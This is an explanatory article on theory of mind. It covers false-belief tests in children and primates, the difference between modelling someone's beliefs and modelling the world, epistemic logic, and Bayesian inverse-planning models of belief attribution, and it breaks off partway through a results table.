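# Theory of mind as a model of other agents' beliefs, and whether AI systems can represent what humans believe

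## What is theory of mind, and why is it tested with false beliefs?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to oneself and others, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. For example, someone who sees a colleague hurry back into the office in the evening might infer that she believes she left her keys there. Psychologists study this capacity in children, adults and other primates, and computer scientists now study it in machines. In the standard test, the experimenter checks whether the subject can predict what a character with a false belief will do.

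The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked in *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* whether an ape attributes mental states at all. They used the word "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and must be inferred, and because these inferences yield predictions about what others will do. They left the question of whether the chimpanzee's theory was good or complete for later.

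### The chimpanzee experiment and the objection to it

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had lived in the laboratory since infancy. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage, trying to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars, or lay outside with a box in the way. In the hardest version, the box was loaded with cement blocks. A trainer paused the tape, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box, and left the room to avoid cueing her. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks. In a later series, she had to choose an intact key over a twisted or broken one for an actor locked in a cage, and a lit wick over an unlit or burnt-out one for an actor shivering beside a heater that wasn't working. She made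 one error in twelve choices in that series.

Premack and Woodruff interpreted Sarah's choices as showing that she attributed to the actor a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They also considered other explanations, including that she might have only imagined herself in the cage and chosen what she would do there. To test this, they showed her either her favourite trainer or a man for whom she showed no affection as the actor. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for the favourite, but only twice out of eight for the other man, for whom she otherwise chose failures or mishaps. Her choices therefore depended on who the actor was.

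None of this rules out a simpler explanation. In these tapes, the actor's beliefs about his predicament are true. The bananas are out of reach, the heater is unlit, and Sarah can see this for herself. An animal that knew a good deal about boxes, keys and heaters, but nothing about minds, could choose the same photographs by working out what would fix the problem.

Premack and Woodruff came close to raising this worry. They wrote that the deeper question was what the animal knows about what someone else knows, as opposed to what it knows about the world. To test this, they showed Sarah an adult and a four-year-old facing the same six tasks. She picked the correct solution five times out of six for each of them. They called the result indeterminate because they only later remembered that children of four and a half can do all six tasks.

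Suppose a predictor knows what an agent wants and has to say where the agent will go to get it. If the agent's belief about the location is true, the predictor can answer correctly from the actual location, without representing the belief at all. When the belief is false, the actual location differs from where the agent thinks it is, so the prediction depends on which of the two the predictor uses. As the psychologists Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning, a subject who gets this case right understands that the agent's mental state, and not the state of the world, causes the action.

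Three philosophers who replied to the 1978 article steered the discussion towards such cases, though not all for the same reason. Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, wanted a natural and ideally wordless example, and found one in puppet shows. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) recount that Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside, and the children, who know she isn't, squeal with delight at what he is about to discover. Gilbert Harman imagined a chimpanzee watching a second chimpanzee see a banana go into a pot. While the second is distracted, someone moves the banana to another pot. The question is whether the first chimpanzee expects the second to reach into the original pot.

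Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, proposed letting the chimpanzee see someone turn a key while the actor is looking away, or sneak a box off behind a screen. An animal might in principle predict what the actor will do from rules about behaviour alone. Bennett argued that crediting it with beliefs about beliefs would be justified if those rules had become very complicated while the mental explanation stayed simple. Experimenters can make that comparison only if they control exactly what evidence the animal has about what the actor has seen.

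Bennett also pointed out that we can infer what an agent believes from its actions only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. The tests below therefore hold the desire fixed (the character wants her marble back) and vary the belief.

### Change of location

Wimmer and Perner (1983) turned the idea into an experiment for children. In the usual telling, a boy called Max puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to the green cupboard. When Max comes back, the experimenter asks the child where he will look for it. The right answer is the blue cupboard. Wimmer and Perner gave children aged three to nine two short sketches of this form. To answer correctly, a child has to keep in mind both where the chocolate is and where Max believes it is, and recognise that his belief is false.

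The version that most people now know is the Sally-Anne task. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the Autistic Child Have a "Theory of Mind"?*, simplified the story and acted it out with two dolls. It runs like this:

1. The experimenter introduces the dolls and asks the child which is which (the naming question).
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
3. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box.
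4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble (the belief question).
5. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was at the beginning (the memory question).

Sixty-one children took part. Of the 27 with no diagnosis, 23 answered the belief question correctly (85%), as did 12 of the 14 with Down syndrome (86%) and 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%). The success of the children with Down syndrome makes it hard to attribute the autistic children's failures to learning disability in general. Every child got the naming, reality and memory questions right. The experimenters ran the scene twice, and both times all 16 autistic children who failed pointed to where the marble really was, whereas children who were guessing would have varied their answers.

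That result made the test famous, but in every study some autistic children have passed. Researchers have since become less sure that a missing theory of mind explains autism.

### Unexpected contents, and the age at which children pass

The other standard task doesn't use a story. The experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a familiar brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties." The experimenter opens the tube to show that it holds pencils (candles in some versions), closes it again, and asks what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is in it. A child who can represent the other child's belief says "Smarties," while a child who answers from the facts says "pencils."

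The experimenter can also ask the child what she thought was in the tube before it was opened. Three-year-olds tend to get this wrong as well. They say they thought it held pencils, which Barreau (1999) remarks is odd, since they said otherwise less than ten seconds earlier. By some accounts, children do no better when asked only to repeat what they said. Their trouble with their own past beliefs suggests that the difficulty is not limited to other people's minds. But a child who cannot report her own words may also have a problem with memory, so her error may not come only from difficulty understanding beliefs.

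The usual reference for the age pattern is a 2001 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many separate experiments) by Wellman, Cross and Watson. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) cite it for the finding that children younger than four to five typically fail both tasks by saying where or what the object really is. Moll, Kane and McGowan (2016) add that three-year-olds in various cultures do this with confidence. Children make the same kind of error at about the same age on both tasks, which is informative because the tasks make rather different demands. One has a story with two characters to follow, and the other has a tube. A separate dispute concerns experiments that record where infants and apes look, without asking them anything, and that have suggested a much earlier or wider sensitivity to false belief.

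### What the control questions settle

The naming, reality and memory questions rule out some mundane explanations for a wrong answer. A child who passes them has not mixed up the dolls, missed the move or forgotten where the marble started, so she has the facts she needs to work out what Sally believes.

A child who knows each fact separately may still be unable to use them together, though. Bloom and German point out that the belief question is demanding even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false. She has to follow two characters through a story, realize that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both the old location and the new one, and resist pointing to where she knows the object is. Several studies have found that children's understanding of false belief improves along with their self-control, as measured by games in which they must suppress an obvious response.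 So a child who fails the belief question may understand false beliefs but be unable to meet the task's other demands.

To check for this, researchers need a task that is just as hard but doesn't require reasoning about a mind. *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, published in The Transmitter, describes one that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally puts a ball in the basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it there. Anne then moves the ball to the box. Before seeing the picture, the child has to predict where the ball will be in it. The photograph, like Sally's belief, shows where the ball used to be, and in both tasks the child is tempted to name its real location. A child who fails both tasks probably has a general difficulty, while one who fails only the belief task has a difficulty with belief. Later experiments found that many autistic children fail only the belief task.

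Passes need checking as well. With two hiding places, a child could score perfectly by always naming the one where the object is not. Control questions would not reveal this, because the child has to know the facts they ask about to follow the rule. A true-belief version would reveal it. If Sally watches Anne move the marble, the rule gives "basket" when the right answer is "box". Children do fail some true-belief versions, which would cast doubt on the whole method if it meant that they had been passing the false-belief versions by such a rule. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) modified the true-belief tasks and found that children no longer had difficulty after some of the changes, which they take as support for the ordinary interpretation, that children pass false-belief tasks by understanding belief. A subtler rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, gives the right answer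 in both versions and is much harder to distinguish from an understanding of belief.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's belief about the world. Suppose Sally looks back through the window on her way out and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her looking. Sally now believes, correctly, that the marble is in the box, while Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. To predict whether Anne will be surprised when Sally walks straight to the box, an observer has to take into account Anne's false second-order belief.

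Perner and Wimmer (1985), in *"John thinks that Mary thinks that…"*, tested children aged five to ten on what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Children generally pass such tests about two years after they pass the first-order ones. More layers can be added, as in "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", but people struggle with long chains, and Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps.

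### Terms for machines

A language model is a neural network, a large system of adjustable numbers, that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions or hold a conversation. Current models routinely pass tests based on the classic false-belief stories. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. In training from human feedback, people called evaluators judge a model's answers or actions, and the developers adjust the model to make the kinds of behaviour that evaluators rated highly more likely. The user is the person talking to the system, and the operator is the party that deploys or supervises it.

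## How does a model of someone's beliefs differ from a model of the world?

A world model is a system's representation of how things are and how they change. A child who watches the Sally-Anne scene has a world model in which the marble ends up in the box. A belief model is a representation of what a particular agent thinks is true, which the system keeps separate from its own world model. A child who passes the test has a belief model of Sally in which the marble is in the basket.

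A model of someone's beliefs and a model of the world can describe the same object, but they differ in four ways. A belief model can contain claims that the system considers false. It changes with what the agent perceives, even when the system has perceived more. It depends on how the agent thinks of a thing, so two names for the same thing aren't always interchangeable. To predict what the agent will do, the system must also combine the belief model with information about what the agent wants.

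### Holding a content without treating it as true

The psychologist Alan Leslie came to the first of these differences through pretend play. Between about 18 and 24 months, children begin to treat a banana as a telephone or an empty cup as full of tea. In *Pretense and Representation* (1987), he asked why this doesn't disrupt what they are learning about the world. If a child stored "this banana is a telephone" with everything else she knew, her idea of a telephone would come to include bananas. After a few such games she could no longer pretend, because she would believe the banana was a telephone.

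In Leslie's solution, the child copies her ordinary representation and puts the copy inside something like quotation marks, which he calls decoupling. The copy loses its normal connection to what is true, so the child can alter it freely while the original still guides how she treats the actual banana. The result is a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation, with three parts: an agent, a relation and a quoted content, as in "mother pretends 'this banana is a telephone'". A later version in Leslie (1994) adds the real object, so that mother pretends *of the banana* that "it is a telephone". The same form works for beliefs, as in Sally believes of the marble that "it is in the basket".

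The child can still reason with decoupled content. If she pretends that the empty cup holds tea and then turns it over, she can use what she knows about liquids to work out that the table is now wet in the game. Leslie's rule is that any conclusion from decoupled content stays decoupled. Reasoning about beliefs needs the same rule. If Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket and that the basket is in the kitchen, an observer can conclude that Sally thinks the marble is in the kitchen, but not that it is there.

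A person can hold a false belief without decoupling. Someone who jumps up because she thinks she sees a spider on the table has only one representation of the table, and it is inaccurate. Sally is in the same position, since she is thinking about a marble and not about a belief. The child watching her does need decoupling, to keep Sally's belief about the marble separate from the child's own.

If two-year-olds can decouple, we need to explain why they don't pass the Sally-Anne task for another two years. Leslie, Friedman and German (2004) attribute the delay to a separate selection process, which develops slowly through the preschool years and beyond. Josef Perner, who had helped design the Max task, thought in 1991 that children can't represent something *as* a representation, which can be right or wrong about the world, until they are about four. He reserved the word "metarepresentation"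 for this ability. On his account, a two-year-old who pretends is thinking about a different situation, but not yet about anyone's representation of it. Friedman and Leslie (2007) describe a continuing debate over whether early pretence needs any concept of a mental state.

### Two names for one thing

Leslie noticed that pretence has the same peculiarities as sentences about mental states. "John believes the cat is white" can be true whether or not the cat is white. "Jacqueline believes the king of France is bald" can be true even if there is no king of France. A true sentence about a belief can also become false when you replace a name in it with another name for the same person.

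His example dates from 1987, when Margaret Thatcher was prime minister of Britain. If the prime minister lived at 10 Downing Street, then so did Mrs Thatcher. But Sarah-Jane could believe that the prime minister lived there without believing that Mrs Thatcher did, because she might not know they were the same person. The philosopher W. V. Quine called this referential opacity. The puzzle goes back to Gottlob Frege, who discussed "the morning star" and "the evening star", both names for Venus.

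Opacity matters in practice to anyone who tracks other people's beliefs. Suppose a nurse learns that the patient in bed four is the hospital's new director. She can merge her records of the patient and the director in her own world model, but she has to keep them separate in her model of a colleague who hasn't heard the news. Otherwise, she will wrongly expect the colleague to greet the patient as the director.

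### Belief in terms of possible worlds

Logicians can describe these differences exactly, using epistemic logic for knowledge and doxastic logic for belief. The standard treatment of both goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* applies it to false-belief tasks.

The model consists of a set of possible worlds, each of them a complete way that things might be, and a relation R for each agent. "w R_i v" means that in world w, agent i regards world v as possible. Belief then has this definition:

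B_i φ is true in world w if and only if φ is true in every world v such that w R_i v.

Sally believes the marble is in the basket if it is there in every world she considers possible.

Knowledge (K_i) has the same definition plus a condition called reflexivity, which requires w R_i w for every world w, so the agent always counts the actual world as possible. If i knows φ in world w, then φ is true in every world that i regards as possible, including w itself. This gives the axiom "if i knows φ, then φ". Belief does not require reflexivity, so the agent may have ruled out the actual world, and the axiom "if i believes φ, then φ" fails.

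As Bolander explains, this is the only difference between the two in Hintikka's system. Both require the agent to regard at least one world as possible (seriality), so she cannot believe both φ and its negation. Both also keep transitivity, which ensures that if she believes something, she believes that she believes it.

Two possible worlds are enough to describe the scene after Anne moves the marble. The marble is in the box in the actual world, w0, and in the basket in the other, w1. In w0, Anne considers only w0 possible, and Sally considers only w1 possible. So Anne believes that the marble is in the box, and Sally believes that it is in the basket.

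The logic also shows why an observer has to decouple. Hintikka pointed out that knowledge passes from one person to another in a way that belief doesn't. If I know that you know φ, then φ must be true and I can claim to know it too. But I can believe that you believe φ without believing φ myself. Bolander shows what would happen otherwise. A child who passes the test believes that the marble is not in the basket, and believes that Sally believes it is:

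B_child ¬basket ∧ B_child B_Sally basket

If beliefs passed from one person to another as knowledge does, B_child B_Sally basket would give B_child basket, contradicting the child's belief that the marble isn't in the basket. She would also run into a contradiction if she assumed that everybody believes whatever she believes. B_child ¬basket would then give B_child B_Sally ¬basket, so she would think Sally believes both that the marble is in the basket and that it isn't. A child who follows either principle can't attribute a false belief to anyone. She could still answer "basket" if she mistakenly believed the marble was there, which is one reason to ask her where it really is.

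Possible worlds also account for Sarah-Jane's case. In some of the worlds she regards as possible, the prime minister is someone other than Mrs Thatcher, so what is true of one in those worlds needn't be true of the other.

However, this definition implies that an agent believes everything that follows logically from her beliefs, which no real person does. If φ is true in all the worlds she regards as possible, then so are all of φ's logical consequences. *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* questions, for this kind of reason, whether epistemic logic can model how real agents think about other minds. The idealisation matters little in a story about one marble, but it would matter a good deal for predicting what someone believes about a long mathematical proof.

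### Updating on what the agent perceived

So far the model describes a single moment. A belief model also needs a rule for change. Let s be the state of the world, b_i what agent i takes that state to be, and e an event. Let u be the function that gives the new state after an event. In the simplest case, the rule is:

s′ = u(s, e)

b_i′ = u(b_i, e) if i observes e, and b_i′ = b_i if not

The world changes with every event. The agent's belief changes only with events that she observes. In the Sally-Anne story, this gives:

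| Event | Where the marble is | Does Sally observe the event? | Where Sally thinks it is | Where Anne thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | Basket | Yes | Basket | Basket |
| Sally leaves | Basket | Yes | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | Box | No | Basket | Box |
| Sally returns | Box | Yes | Basket | Box |

Sally keeps her false belief when she returns to the room, because she doesn't see inside the basket. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks (2013)* makes this persistence an explicit rule, the "principle of inertia", by which an agent keeps a belief over time unless they come to believe something to the contrary.

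Bolander derives the same result in dynamic epistemic logic, which adds events to the possible-worlds model. He describes Anne's move with two events. In the first, which is what actually occurs, the marble goes from the basket to the box. In the second, nothing happens. Anne considers only the first event possible, and Sally considers only the second possible.

To update the model, he pairs every world with every event that can occur in it. Just before the move there is one world, with the marble in the basket, and two possible events, since either the marble is moved or nothing happens. The two pairs become two new worlds, one with the marble in the box and one with it still in the basket. An agent in one pair regards another pair as possible if she regarded both its world and its event as possible. The marble is actually in the box, and Anne regards only that world as possible. Sally regards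 only the world with the marble in the basket as possible, so she has a false belief.

Bolander points out a flaw in this first version. The description of the event already includes the fact that Sally doesn't notice it, so even if she stays in the room and watches, the same calculation still has her believing that the marble is in the basket. It fails the true-belief version of the task, just as a child who always named the empty hiding place would.

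He fixes this by adding propositions to the state of the world that record who currently sees whom. When Anne acts, everyone who sees her believes the action happened, and everyone else believes nothing happened. "Sally sees Anne" becomes false when Sally leaves and true again when she returns, so an ordinary description of "Anne moves the marble" gives the right answer whether Sally stays or goes. This method also needs only two events however many agents there are, while the standard method needs 2^(n−1) + 1 for n agents, or 513 for ten.

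In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) built the method into a humanoid robot, using neural networks to turn sensor data into descriptions of actions. The robot passed a fairly general class of false-belief tasks with people and could volunteer information that they needed.

The simple rule doesn't account for correction or suspicion. Suppose Anne tells Sally that the marble is in the box. If the announcement just removes every world in which that is false, it removes all the worlds that Sally regarded as possible. By the definition above, she then believes everything, including contradictions, because when no worlds remain, any φ is trivially true in all of them. Correcting a false belief therefore requires a further rule for revising it. The simple rule also ignores what Sally might suspect. If she knew that Anne wanted the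 marble, she might guess what had happened while she was out. Bolander omits this because the task does too, but a realistic belief model would need to include what people infer as well as what they see, probably with probabilities attached.

### From belief to action

You can predict where a rolling marble will stop from its speed, the slope and other physical facts, but to predict where Sally will go, you need to know what she wants as well as what she believes. She believes the marble is in the basket, so she will reach into the basket if she wants it and use the box if she wants to avoid it.

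The simplest way to formalise this is to give each agent a goal, G_i, and predict that she will choose an action that achieves G_i in every world she considers possible. Reaching into the basket gets Sally her marble in all of those worlds, but not in the actual world, which she has ruled out.

The same action can therefore come from opposite beliefs. Someone who goes to the basket may want the marble and think it is there, or may want to avoid the marble and think it is in the box. This is why Bennett warned about inferring beliefs from actions alone.

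### How much there is to keep track of

Keeping a separate model for each person takes space. Suppose there are n yes-or-no facts and k people, and a tracker stores one value for each fact in its own world model. It also stores what each person believes about each fact, which adds nk values. If it includes second-order beliefs, it stores what each person thinks each of the others believes, which adds nk(k − 1) more. Leaving out people's beliefs about their own beliefs, the total is:

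n(1 + k + k(k − 1))

With 10 facts and 3 people, the total is 10 × (1 + 3 + 6) = 100 values, compared with 10 for the world alone. Each further level of nesting adds k − 1 times as many values as the level before it, where k is the number of people, so a third level would add 120 values and a fourth 240.

These numbers apply only if everyone has a definite opinion about every fact. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 2^10 = 1,024 possible worlds. To record any possible state of uncertainty, the tracker would have to mark each of those worlds as open or ruled out, which takes 1,024 values per person at the first level instead of 10.

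A tracker can avoid storing most of this by recording only the exceptions. It can assume that other people share its view of the world unless it has a reason to think otherwise. In the Sally-Anne story, the only exception about the world is where Sally thinks the marble is. The more people agree, the fewer exceptions the tracker has to store, but it still has to follow who saw what to notice when a new one arises.

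### Is a belief model just a bigger world model?

People's beliefs are part of the world. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is a fact about her, just as her hair colour is. A belief model could therefore be seen as only a world model with more facts in it, 100 instead of 10 in the example.

This is right about what the system represents. A sufficiently complete world model would include everyone's beliefs, and nothing requires a system to store them separately. But the system has to use facts about beliefs differently from other facts. "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is true even though the marble is not in the basket. The system must not reason about the marble as if Sally's belief were true, but it must draw conclusions about Sally from that belief, using the same knowledge of baskets and kitchens that it uses for everything else. So a world model that includes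 beliefs still needs a part with the four features described above.

The objection raises a real difficulty, because a system could store facts about Sally that help predict her behaviour without storing what she believes. For example, it might have learned only a switch, a hidden state that turns on when someone is out of the room while an object moves and makes the object's old location a more likely answer. The switch would predict where Sally looks, but it wouldn't help predict whether she would let a friend throw the basket away.

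A system that stores the content of Sally's belief can answer that question. It records "the marble is in the basket" as something Sally believes, and can combine this with her other beliefs and with various desires. It can use the same belief to predict where she will look, what she will tell a friend, and that she will object if someone takes the basket to the dump.

Even this is less than representing the content as a belief, something that Sally takes to be true and may be wrong about. Leslie argues that representing a belief as a belief requires the concept of belief. The difference matters when two people have different attitudes to the same content. If one mother pretends that a banana is a telephone and another believes it, "this is a telephone" is stored under both their names, but only the one who believes it will be puzzled when nobody answers. A system that represents Sally's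 belief as a belief can also recognise that she is mistaken and that looking inside the basket would correct her.

Researchers can easily mistake evidence of one of these abilities for evidence of another. For example, if they can read from a language model's internal states where Sally thinks the marble is, they have found information about her belief, but the model might not use that information as a belief, or at all.

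### Does attributing knowledge come first?

It may also be possible to understand other minds without modelling beliefs. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) argue in *Knowledge before belief* that people and other primates can represent what someone *knows* without first representing what she believes. Many philosophers have assumed that representing belief comes first, because they analyse knowledge as a true belief that meets some further conditions.

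Phillips and colleagues identify knowledge by four features. We can represent someone as knowing only what we ourselves take to be true. Knowledge is also more than true belief. If John's house key has fallen out of his pocket but a spare he forgot about is in another, his belief that he has a key on him is true only by luck. Others can know things that we don't, so we can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where ourselves. Finally, people can gain knowledge by seeing, hearing or reasoning, so it isn't tied to one sense.

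They draw on studies of children, monkeys and adults. Three-year-olds can often say whether someone knows what is in a closed container, before they can pass a false-belief task. In an experiment with rhesus monkeys, a person watched an object go into one of two boxes. The monkeys looked longer when she reached into the wrong box, as if they hadn't expected it. When the object changed boxes while she looked away, they looked equally long whichever box she chose, so they seemed to have no expectation about where she would reach. Adults are quicker to judge what someone knows than what someone believes.

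*Actual Knowledge*, a reply by Phillips and his co-authors to the commentaries on their article, explains that an observer can attribute knowledge using a single representation of the world and keeping track of which parts of it other people know about. To attribute a belief, she needs a second representation, because the belief may not match the world.

In a 2019 experiment by Horschler, Santos and MacLean, monkeys and an experimenter both saw a piece of fruit go into a container. A screen then blocked the experimenter's view. In some trials, the fruit came out of the container and went back in. In others, the container moved off the fruit and then back over it. Either way, everything ended where it had started. The monkeys still expected the experimenter to reach for the right place when only the container had moved, but not when the fruit had moved.

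This is hard to reconcile with the update rule for beliefs. The experimenter saw neither movement, so under that rule her belief stays the same, and true, in both cases. A monkey that followed the rule would expect her to reach correctly each time. The results fit better if monkeys track whether she knows where the fruit is, and stop treating her as knowing once it moves without her seeing.

A simpler mechanism might do this as well. One commentary discusses the possibility that an animal just tags the objects that someone else has seen, and removes the tag if the object moves unseen. The objection is that apes can treat others as knowing things that the apes themselves don't. In one study, chimpanzees and bonobos could see that a human competitor had watched someone hide food, but couldn't see where it went. They tended to choose the container that the competitor reached for. They ignored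 the reach when they had seen the food in the other container, so they weren't following it blindly. It is unclear how they could have tagged food whose location they didn't know.

The claim that other primates don't attribute beliefs is less secure. *Evolutionary foundations of knowledge and belief attribution in nonhuman primates (2021)*, another of the commentaries, cites experiments in which great apes and macaques looked towards the place where an agent falsely believed an object was, before the agent acted. It proposes that the abilities to attribute knowledge and belief are both evolutionarily old. Phillips and his co-authors had already raised doubts about such looking tests, some of which have failed to replicate in humans. They reply in *Actual Knowledge* that even if the results hold, nobody has found a species that attributes beliefs but not knowledge. *Knowledge before belief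 in non‐human primates (2026)* argues that the primate evidence fits the presence of belief attribution better than its absence.

That article also doubts that attributing beliefs is as demanding as its opponents suppose. The storage example partly supports this, because with 10 facts and 3 people, recording who knows what takes 30 values beyond the world model, as many as recording what each person believes about each fact. If knowledge is easier to track than belief, the reason must be something other than storage, perhaps that tracking knowledge doesn't require reasoning separately within each person's view of the world.

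Other commentators accept that knowledge is special but dispute what it is. Nagel (2020) agrees that people ordinarily attribute knowledge rather than true belief in simple cases, but proposes that people understand knowledge as a state that *necessarily* ties someone to the truth. Phillips and his co-authors doubt that monkeys can represent anything as necessary. They are more sympathetic to Ninan's suggestion that to believe something is to act as if one knew it. Belief attribution would then build on knowledge attribution, because an observer would attribute a belief by imagining a way the world could have been and treating the agent as someone who knows about that world.

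Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription*, argue that whether knowledge ascription comes before belief ascription depends on the type of knowledge. Noticing that someone has seen an object is much simpler than recognising that she knows about it under one name and not another, as with Sarah-Jane and the prime minister.

*Actual Knowledge* goes further and claims that false beliefs should never have been the central test of theory of mind, since cases in which someone else knows more than we do reveal more about the basic ability. That may be right for theory of mind as a whole, but it doesn't give researchers another way to test for a belief model. A system can sort people into those who know where the marble is and those who don't by using its own world model and a record of who saw the move. "Sally doesn't know where the marble is" is true, but we can't predict from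 it whether she will go to the basket, search the whole room or ask Anne.

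## How can an agent's beliefs be worked out from what it sees and does?

In the Sally-Anne story, we know what Sally saw, what she missed and what she wants. In ordinary life, an observer has to infer some of this. If a flatmate who wants a snack walks to a cupboard that has no biscuits in it, she may be mistaken about where the biscuits are, or she may want something else.

The observer can infer the flatmate's beliefs from what she does and from her perceptual access, meaning what she was in a position to see, hear or be told. Bayesian theory of mind combines the two in a model of how perception leads to belief and how belief leads to action. The observer then uses the model to work backwards from her action to her belief.

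Inverse planning means working backward from an observed action to the beliefs and desires that would make it sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as a model of how people understand actions. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), by the same researchers, applied it to beliefs and desires together.

### A forward model and its inversion

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a detailed version and compared it with human judgements. Their forward model has three steps:

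1. The agent perceives whatever is in her line of sight.
2. She combines this with her earlier beliefs to form new ones.
3. She chooses actions that she expects, given her beliefs, to satisfy her desires at little cost.

The update rule for the Sally-Anne story gave each agent one definite belief. In this model, a belief is a set of probabilities, so the agent can think that the biscuits are probably in cupboard A. A desire is a set of utilities, numbers for how much she would like each outcome. The expected utility of an action, EU(a), is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, minus a penalty for the effort it takes.

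People don't always choose the best action, so the model allows for slips. For an agent with belief b and desire d, the probability of action a is:

P(a | b, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best action more often. With two options, she picks the better one nine times out of ten when β times the difference in expected utility is about 2.2.

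Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

The prior, P(b, d), is how probable the observer considered that combination of belief and desire before the agent acted. The likelihood, P(a | b, d), comes from the forward model. The observer multiplies the two for every combination, then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get posterior probabilities that add up to 1.

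The version that Baker and his co-authors used also includes the situation S, what the agent perceives O, and her beliefs before and after perceiving it, B0 and B1:

P(B0, B1, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B1, D) × P(B1 | O, B0) × P(O | S) × P(B0, D, S)

From right to left, the factors are the prior, perception, the change in belief and the choice of action. The situation is one of the unknowns, so an observer can also use this formula to learn about things that only the agent can see.

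### Which cupboard?

Suppose the tea is in cupboard A and the biscuits are in cupboard B, and the flatmate goes to A. Before she moves, we think there is a 0.3 chance that she believes the biscuits are in A and a 0.7 chance that she believes they are in B. Whatever she believes about the biscuits, we think there is a 0.9 chance that she wants them and a 0.1 chance that she wants tea. If she wants tea, or wants biscuits and believes they are in A, she goes to A with probability 0.9. Otherwise, she goes there with probability 0.1.

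| She wants | She thinks the biscuits are in | Prior | Chance she goes to A | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | A | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.61 |
| Biscuits | B | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.16 |
| Tea | A | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.07 |
| Tea | B | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.396, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability that she thinks the biscuits are in A has risen from 0.3 to 0.68 (0.61 + 0.07), and a false belief is now the most likely explanation. The probability that she wants tea has also risen, from 0.1 to 0.23.

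So far we have assumed nothing about what she saw. Now suppose the biscuits used to be in A, and someone moved them to B. If we know that she missed the move, we might start with a 0.95 chance that she thinks they are in A. If we know that she watched it, we might start with 0.05. The rest of the calculation stays the same:

| Her perceptual access | Chance she thinks "in A", before | Chance she thinks "in A", after | Chance she wants tea, after |
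|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| She missed the move | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| She watched the move | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

A person's walk to a cupboard can be evidence of a false belief or of a taste for tea, depending on what she saw beforehand. If she didn't see an object being moved out of the cupboard, we can already put the probability that she falsely believes it is still there at 0.95, and her walk only raises that to 0.99. This is also why a child can say where Sally will look for her marble in the Sally-Anne test before Sally does anything.

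If she watched the move, there is still a 0.40 chance that she wanted biscuits, knew where they were and went to the wrong cupboard by accident. This probability depends heavily on how often we think she makes such mistakes. If she goes to the cupboard that fits her belief and desire 99% of the time instead of 90%, the probability that she wants tea rises from 0.42 to 0.65.

### The food trucks

Baker and his co-authors tested whether people make such inferences. In their animations, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, which has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

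People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. There is no Mexican truck in the scene, so an observer who assumed that people's goals are the things they walk towards could not have reached this answer.

In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs. The researchers compared the ratings for 73 scenarios with the predictions of the full model and three rival models. In one rival, the student always knows where the trucks are, so he can never have a false belief. In another, walking takes no effort. The third predicted the ratings from cues such as whether he moved towards a truck, without representing his mind.

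In the second experiment, participants couldn't see what was in any of the three spots where food carts might be. They knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They had to work out from his path which cart was where. In one case, he could see the north spot from the start, walked until he could see the west spot, and then returned north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. This makes sense if he found the Afghan cart closed and went back for his second choice.

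The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship:

| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
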